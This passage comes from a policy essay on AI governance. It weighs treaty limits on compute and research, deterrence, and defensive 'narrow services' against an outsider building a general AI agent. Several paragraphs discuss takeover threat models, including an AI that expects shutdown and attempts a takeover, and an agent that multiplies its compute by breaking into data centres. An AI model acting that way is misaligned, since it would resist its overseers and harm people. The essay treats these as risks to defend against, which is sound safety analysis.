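If methods stopped improving, the ceiling would not have to fall. The MIRI draft therefore bans or restricts research that would make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans or restricts research on training one model across many scattered computers, and on better chips and how to make them. Larger legal training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so legal projects could not automatically adopt a forbidden discovery.

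Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor the most important AI researchers. They count about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies and think only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Officials could interview these researchers, track where they work, and protect those who report violations. They could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and governments could not watch all of them.

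The transformer, which came out of work on translation, shows how easily an important discovery could escape notice. Its experiments used 1/250 of the compute that would require a report under the MIRI draft, so the researchers would probably have had no reason to contact an inspector until after the discovery, when others could already have copied it.

Secrecy rules have had mixed results in other fields. Since 1946, the United States has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it is created, although no court has settled whether this is constitutional. It also used arms-export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996. AI is more like cryptography than nuclear weapons in that people can use an idea without a rare material or a large factory. Publication limits are therefore more useful for delaying well-known researchers than for stopping a small group.

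Existing AI models could also carry on the forbidden research. When Scher and colleagues drafted the agreement, they thought running the models of August 2025 would probably not advance AI research much. A year later, Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 percent of its AI research and development. An agreement that began now would have to monitor what people do with existing models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

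### Threats in place of trust

Some proposals rely less on inspection. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that rival states can deter each other. If one state tries to dominate through AI, the others can sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case by attacking its data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They also want governments to track advanced chips, prevent smuggling and protect model weights from theft, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors.

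This approach could restrain a large state that refused to sign anything, the case where a narrow-services regime looks weakest. It works best while a general agent needs a huge data centre, which rivals can see and damage. It does little to stop a project that fits into a few rented rooms. States also have to agree, at least tacitly, on what counts as a dangerous project. Otherwise, one side may attack a data centre that the other considers ordinary, which could start a war.

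The MIRI draft includes force as a last resort, after signatories have tried diplomacy, sanctions and trade restrictions. The draft would also make an attack easier by gathering chips in known places, where other countries could disable them if their owner broke the agreement.

### The slowed window

Suppose the regime stops hardware progress altogether, and software efficiency for an outsider grows only 1.3-fold or twofold a year. Nobody has measured how fast it grows under such a regime. The lower rate matches Byrnes's estimate for improvements to the basic learning algorithm alone, and the higher is a little below Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for large runs.

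| Software factor per year | $1 billion to $1 million, hardware frozen | $10 billion to $1 million, hardware frozen | $1 billion to $1 million, hardware improving 1.49× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 26 years | 35 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 13 years | 6.3 years |
| 3 | 6.3 years | 8.4 years | 4.6 years |

A regime that slows software improvement to a factor of 1.3 a year but lets chips keep improving gets ten years, instead of the 26 it would get if it also froze chips. One that freezes chips but leaves software improving by a factor of 3 a year gets little more than six. The two limits together give far more time than either alone, because whichever is left unrestricted soon accounts for most of the fall in cost.

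A single invention could cancel much of the time gained. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size would take 7.5 years off the 26-year window and almost three years off the ten-year one. If the largest buyers left the market and chip rents halved once, the windows would shrink by only 2.6 years and one year respectively.

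These windows apply to builders with $1 million. If a project costs $10 billion today, a builder with $1 billion has to wait 8.8 years to afford it at a software factor of 1.3, or 3.3 years at a factor of 2. Slower progress does not delay a builder who already has $10 billion.

### How long a halt might hold

If only some countries take part in a halt, published estimates of how long it could hold are much shorter than 26 years. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing to stop others, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching the existing frontier, so building a general agent could take longer.

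Gan asks how long two rival countries would keep to an agreement that neither can fully verify. If one catches the other cheating, it restarts its own programme. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating unattractive, yet cheap enough that both still prefer the agreement to a race. As computing power grows, a cheater needs less time, so monitoring has to work faster and costs more. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't work even at the start.

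Those dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, and he presents them as an illustration. The example also shows that deterrence may provide little security. Monitoring that catches 32 percent of cheaters in time is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but the other 68 percent would succeed. To cut that share to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either would be willing to pay for.

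Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, would require a longer halt than any of these. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and start again in 2040. The pause begins only once AI has reached the level of top human experts, so Plan A isn't a narrow-services regime. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the plan's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. The plan was still a nonprofit's proposal when Axios' *First look* (2026) covered it in July.

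Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. Six months later, MIRI still did not expect governments to adopt it directly. It described a gradual path in which the United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. Limits on training would come only after further talks and joint tests of verification. Existing law is much weaker than any of these proposals. The European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but does not forbid such models, and American export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips without limiting what the buyers train.

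## What narrow services could achieve before the window closes

Limits on chips and research lengthen the window, but some outsider will probably be able to afford a general agent eventually. The critics' fifth premise is that narrow services won't help then, because they can neither stop the agent nor protect people from it. Whether that is true depends largely on what people do before then.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks weak systems can't help

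Yudkowsky argues in the sixth point of his 2022 list that the first actors to build AGI must carry out a pivotal act while they are still few. His usual example is using an AI to burn every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI models run. He offers this as a slight overestimate of how much power a real pivotal act would take, not as a recommendation.

Yudkowsky's seventh point is that no weak system could stop everyone on Earth from building AGI, which would take a lot of power. People can't do it now because the builders don't want to stop and are about as capable as anyone who might try to make them. The job needs a system that can work out things its makers could not, so that system can't be safe by being weak. He also reports that nobody in his community has named an act weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop every other project.

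That report is only modest evidence that no such act exists. Suppose someone initially gives a 50 percent chance that one exists, and a 50 percent chance that the community would find it if it did. The failure to find one should lower the probability that one exists to 33 percent, or to 9 percent if the community had a 90 percent chance of finding it. But the community is small, and Yudkowsky says that all known pivotal acts are unacceptable to propose in public, so anyone with a candidate has a reason to keep quiet. The community also searched for a single act, so it would have missed measures that work only in combination.

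The argument itself is stronger, but two of its steps are open to doubt. A system can outperform its makers in one field without being dangerous in others, as AlphaFold 2 does in predicting protein structures. Yudkowsky replies in his eighth point that the best methods for solving problems we want solved also solve problems we don't, just as a system that can drive red cars can drive blue ones. This is convincing for tasks as similar as driving red and blue cars, but much less so for tasks as different as predicting protein structures and planning military strategy. His GPU-burning machines would need broad abilities to find chips all over the world, but not every way of stopping people from building unsafe AI involves overpowering them.

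The other doubtful step is the claim that people can't stop the builders on their own. They mostly lack agreement. If the major powers signed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, they could enforce most of it without a superhuman system. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, a reader who defends Yudkowsky's fourth point adds that a treaty would help drastically. Narrow services that made a treaty easier to verify would therefore contribute to a pivotal outcome, though they couldn't bring it about alone.

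The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, rejects the search for one decisive act. He thinks aligned AI systems can shorten the dangerous period by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up the "free energy" (such as unguarded computers and easy profits) that could otherwise let an unaligned AI grow explosively. He also points out that an AI company with enough power to take away everyone's chips could dictate a new world order, so governments would rightly treat it as a threat to their existence. But his reply covers aligned AI of every kind, including general systems, and doesn't establish that narrow services would be enough.

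Many partial measures can add up to a large reduction in risk. If the yearly risk is 10 percent and ten independent measures each cut it by a fifth, it falls to about 1.1 percent. Over fifty years, however, that leaves a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. Christiano is right that no single measure has to be decisive, but the danger does have to end at some point, as Yudkowsky argues. Partial measures are enough only if people use the time they gain to find a more lasting solution.

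### Drexler's prepared world

Drexler replies that a dangerous agent need not arrive first or alone. In his Future of Humanity Institute report, he distinguishes abilities that are enormous by present standards from what Bostrom called superpowers. By Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined in some field, such as hacking. An agent that hacks a thousand times better than any person would have a superpower today, but not in a world where thousands of security services were just as good.

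Drexler proposes that AI services practise attack and defence in simulations that favour the attacker, and that people deploy the best defences before any dangerous agent exists. Surveillance would then focus on physical capabilities and set an upper limit on what each untrusted actor could do, and security services would block threats that came too close to that limit. Drexler argues that none of this requires solving the alignment of general agents, because a service can design or carry out a security policy without being a general agent.

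The services Drexler describes are superintelligent, but a regime that excluded general models would have far weaker ones. A regime that allowed the full collection would have strong defences but also most of the parts of a general agent. His reply therefore best fits the loosest version of the strategy, which also has the shortest window.

Defenders would need to keep far more computing power than the agent has. At late-2026 rents, $1 million a year pays for about 42 H100s running around the clock. One percent of SpaceX's Colossus 2 is equivalent to 15,000 H100s, or about 360 times as many. A small outsider would start far behind but might catch up. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources. If the agent started with 42 H100s and doubled that number every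 month, by earning money or breaking into data centres, it would reach 15,000 after eight and a half months. A large state outside the regime might have that many from the start.

They would also have to deploy their defences in time. Drexler assumes that nobody opposes them, which is a strong assumption when the defences include worldwide physical surveillance. He wants the security services to be impartial and purely defensive, but acknowledges that supposedly defensive systems can often be used to attack, which is how arms races start. He leaves open who would run these services and how rival powers would come to trust them.

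Finally, there must be no attack that a small force can win. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* explains that attackers have often had the advantage because defenders must secure many weak points, while an attacker needs only one success. If 1,000 sites each have a 99.9 percent chance of holding out, the chance that all of them do is 37 percent. This exaggerates the danger for most targets, since losing one hospital's network is not losing control of the world, but one successful attack with a pathogen that spreads by itself may be enough to win.

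*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* also gives a reason to expect weaker opponents at first. It suggests that an AI that expects its developer to shut it down might attempt a takeover with a small chance of success rather than accept certain defeat. Others might overestimate themselves or have smaller aims. Failed attempts would give defenders practice and governments a reason to act.

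Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs*, expects even powerful, well-behaved AGIs to fail against bad ones in many scenarios, partly because people would not trust them enough. That problem is hard for a narrow-services regime to solve. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes a "digital immune system" that detects attacks and responds before people notice a problem. That speed would help against a fast agent. But a system that watched computer networks, laboratories and power grids together, and acted on its own judgement, would be close to the general agent that the regime forbids. Keeping each defence within one field avoids this, but people then have to coordinate the defences at human speed.

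### Whether the defenders keep their lead

Outside a narrow-services regime, large developers have a built-in advantage as defenders. Pilz and colleagues describe it with a model in two steps:

performance = A(H(investment))

H is the number of operations a given investment buys, which depends on the hardware. A is the performance a developer gets from those operations, which depends on the methods. Improving either produces both the access effect and the performance effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, and the same improvements let large developers train better programs for the same money.

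The two effects together preserve the leader's head start. If costs fall 15-fold a year, a developer with $1 billion reaches each capability about 2.6 years before one with $1 million. The large developer can use its better model during that time to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. In practice the lead has tended to grow, because the largest developers have increased their spending fastest.

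A narrow-services regime stops the performance effect for general models but not the access effect. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar pattern where performance has a natural ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving the leaders little to gain while others could catch up. A ban on general agents would impose a ceiling only on developers who obey it. At the rates above, a builder with $1 million would catch up with a frozen billion-dollar frontier after 2.6 years and then move ahead. Pilz and colleagues also expect the gap to narrow if leading developers merely put safety before new capabilities.

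Members of the regime could keep part of their lead, because they could still build the best service for a bounded job and would own more chips. Pilz and colleagues think that running many more copies can give a substantial advantage even when the models are equally good. However, members would have no experience with a general agent. They could learn from their services how well AI can hack or design proteins, but not how a single system would combine those skills in a long plan.

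### Finding and fixing software flaws

Software security offers the best evidence that a narrow service can be superhuman and still help defenders more than attackers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point to tools that have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Fuzzers bombard a program with unusual inputs until it fails, and symbolic execution engines calculate which inputs would reach each part of the code. Anyone can download these tools, but they have come to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to the systems being tested.

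Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect trouble again, especially for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They consider industry programmes such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but not enough.

Finding a flaw is often quicker than getting the fix to everyone who needs it. The Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 built relied on flaws that defenders had already fixed, but the fixes had not yet reached users. Firefox is an easy case because it normally updates itself. A hospital machine may need its manufacturer's approval for every change and can stay in use for a decade or more.

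Defenders have different amounts of time for different threats. Released models trail the leading closed ones by roughly three to seven months, so defenders have about that long to prepare for each new hacking skill. Browser makers and cloud companies can do a lot in that time, but most hospitals can't. At the measured rates, defenders would have about 2.6 to 4.6 years before a small group could afford a general agent, which is enough time to replace some of the worst equipment but not all of it.

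Drexler notes that practical operating systems can already have mathematical proofs of their security. Writing such proofs would suit a narrow service well, because a simple program can check each one, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. But a proof covers only the specified properties, and it can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

More secure software would make it harder for an agent to steal chips or copy itself onto other people's machines. Yudkowsky says one way an AI could become lethal is by hacking enough machines to build something smarter. Secure software would also protect stored weights from theft, but it would not stop an agent whose owner has paid for the chips it runs on.

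### Detecting and countering pathogens

Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a biological attack takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can act on each of these requirements by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous substances, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work whether or not the attacker has help from AI. They also apply to Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins and persuades somebody to mix the products.

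Screening is limited because it works best on sequences that resemble known dangers, and an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check orders. Pilz and colleagues fear that biology may greatly favour attackers. Even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed by a somewhat weaker model.

They also warn that a narrow service could itself be dangerous. A specialised model of how viral proteins interact with human cells could help someone design a weapon, and might need little compute to train. They estimate that training the original AlphaFold took only 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of what the draft treaty would let anyone use without approval. The biology-only AI that Yudkowsky might exempt from his halt would therefore need its own controls, even though it would hardly help anyone build a general agent.

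After a release, a pathogen can spread faster than people can make a medicine. The first Covid-19 vaccines came into use about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. If 100 people carry a new pathogen and infections double every five days, more than 100 million people will have caught it after 100 days. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but a vaccine that AI designs in an afternoon could still come too late, because testing, making and injecting it take time. Detecting the outbreak four doublings earlier would give 20 more days for this work.

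Preparations made before an attack fit the window much better. Governments could probably stockpile protective equipment and require DNA screening within three to five years if they started now. A universal flu vaccine or broadly effective antiviral drugs might take longer, because the research may not succeed. A bounded service for designing vaccines could help considerably with that research, provided its operators denied access to people who wanted to use it to create a disease.

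### Checking whether others obey the limits

Services that verify compliance could help stop people from building an unsafe agent, while the other defences only make such an agent less dangerous. One could search satellite images for data centres, another could look for unusual electricity use, and a third could match chip sales against inspectors' records. None of them needs open-ended goals, and a person can decide what to do about each result.

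Narrow services for detecting illegal AI training would work much better for large sites than small ones. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of illegal sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of legal ones. Among 10,000 industrial sites, it would raise about 100 false alarms, which inspectors could investigate, but among 100 million homes it would raise about a million. As methods improve and a dangerous training run needs fewer chips, the detector has to check more and more sites.

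Chip features that report or limit how a chip is used could help, but they take time to develop. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner considers them potentially promising for checking an agreement between the United States and China, though they need much more technical work. She is pessimistic about using them against terrorists. Scher and colleagues' figures imply that adding tamper-resistant features to existing chips would take three to seven years. If costs keep falling at the measured rates, a small group might be able to afford a general agent sooner. Declaring and inspecting large sites could begin within months, so inspection would have to slow the fall in cost until the chip features were ready.

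### Resilience instead of restriction

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It recommends also reducing the harm a given ability does once it has spread.

Toner thinks building defences is the only realistic long-term approach to misuse, because terrorists need only a fixed level of AI ability, and that level keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares keeping it from them to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to investigate anyone with a large plot of land. She calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its spread an adaptation buffer, and wants governments to use it to build defences. Modest restrictions can lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts can make it start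 sooner.

Kapoor and Narayanan add that restriction depends on one chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat restriction, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they also argue that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse. *AI is not normal technology* rejects their premise but argues that their policies may still be right, because it is even more important not to slow down defenders if the technology is dangerous.

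Critics usually reply that some attacks leave no time to adapt. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, expect that restricting access to some abilities will become increasingly necessary as AI improves. Toner concedes that her approach may fail if progress is very fast, and she is much less hopeful that it would work against an AI that escapes control. People have long adapted to criminals with better tools, but they have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Her case for resilience is therefore much stronger for misuse of narrow services and stolen models than for the catastrophe the critics describe.

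Yudkowsky imagines an attack so complete that everyone dies in the same second. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano thinks AI is very unlikely to gain that ability in a sudden leap. He expects that before any AI can do this, somewhat weaker systems will either have killed people in less dramatic ways or transformed human research. But his view assumes that AI develops in the open and in small steps. If a regime held general AI back for fifteen years while chips and methods improved, an outsider's first agent could be a much bigger step beyond anything the defenders had seen. The regime would have to keep improving its defensive services throughout the delay, or the delay would make Yudkowsky's scenario more plausible.

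### When delay is worth having

A delay can be valuable without a permanent defence if people use it to learn how to build a general agent safely. The amount of safety research they complete is:

research completed = original window × speed-up of safety research ÷ speed-up of the clock

The length of the window depends on how fast the cost of building a general agent falls. The table assumes a ten-year window and measures research in years of work at the pace expected without AI services.

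| Speed-up of safety research | Speed-up of the clock | Actual window | Research completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 years | 10 years' worth |
| 2× | None | 10 years | 20 years' worth |
| 2× | 1.5× | 6.7 years | 13.3 years' worth |
| 2× | 2× | 5 years | 10 years' worth |
| 1.5× | 2× | 5 years | 7.5 years' worth |

If services double the speed of both safety research and the research that makes unsafe general AI cheaper to build, the same amount of safety research gets done before the window closes, but there is half as much time for everything else. If Yudkowsky is right that the safety problem could easily take thirty years, a ten-year window is enough only if services speed up safety research three times as much as the other research. General research assistants seem unlikely to do that, since safety took only about 6 percent of the computing used for AI research in Anthropic's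 sample week. A service that only looked for faults in trained models would have a better chance.

Christiano is more hopeful about research assistants. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up work on alignment. He also argues that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so people could use ideas they would not have had themselves. Yudkowsky doubts that people could check the proposals that matter most. This disagreement affects how much a regime gains from its research services, because alignment has no simple test like a proof checker.

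Safety researchers also need systems to study. Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous. If so, decades with only narrow services might teach people little about general agents. Christiano thinks researchers can learn a lot from small-scale models of failure and from trial and error before the decisive attempt. If he is right, a regime could make good progress by letting safety researchers use existing general models under guard, though it would have to protect those models from theft.

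Governments could use the same years to build institutions, such as an inspectorate that rival states trust or a working system for screening DNA orders. AI services can draft the rules quickly, but parliaments still have to pass them, and inspectors have to earn a reputation over many inspections. Institutions therefore depend more on how many years the window lasts than on how much research fits into it. Kapoor and Narayanan say resilience is neglected because it needs competent, ordinary policymaking from many bodies at once, which the American federal government is not good at. If the window lasts three years, the United States would have to rely on the government it already has.
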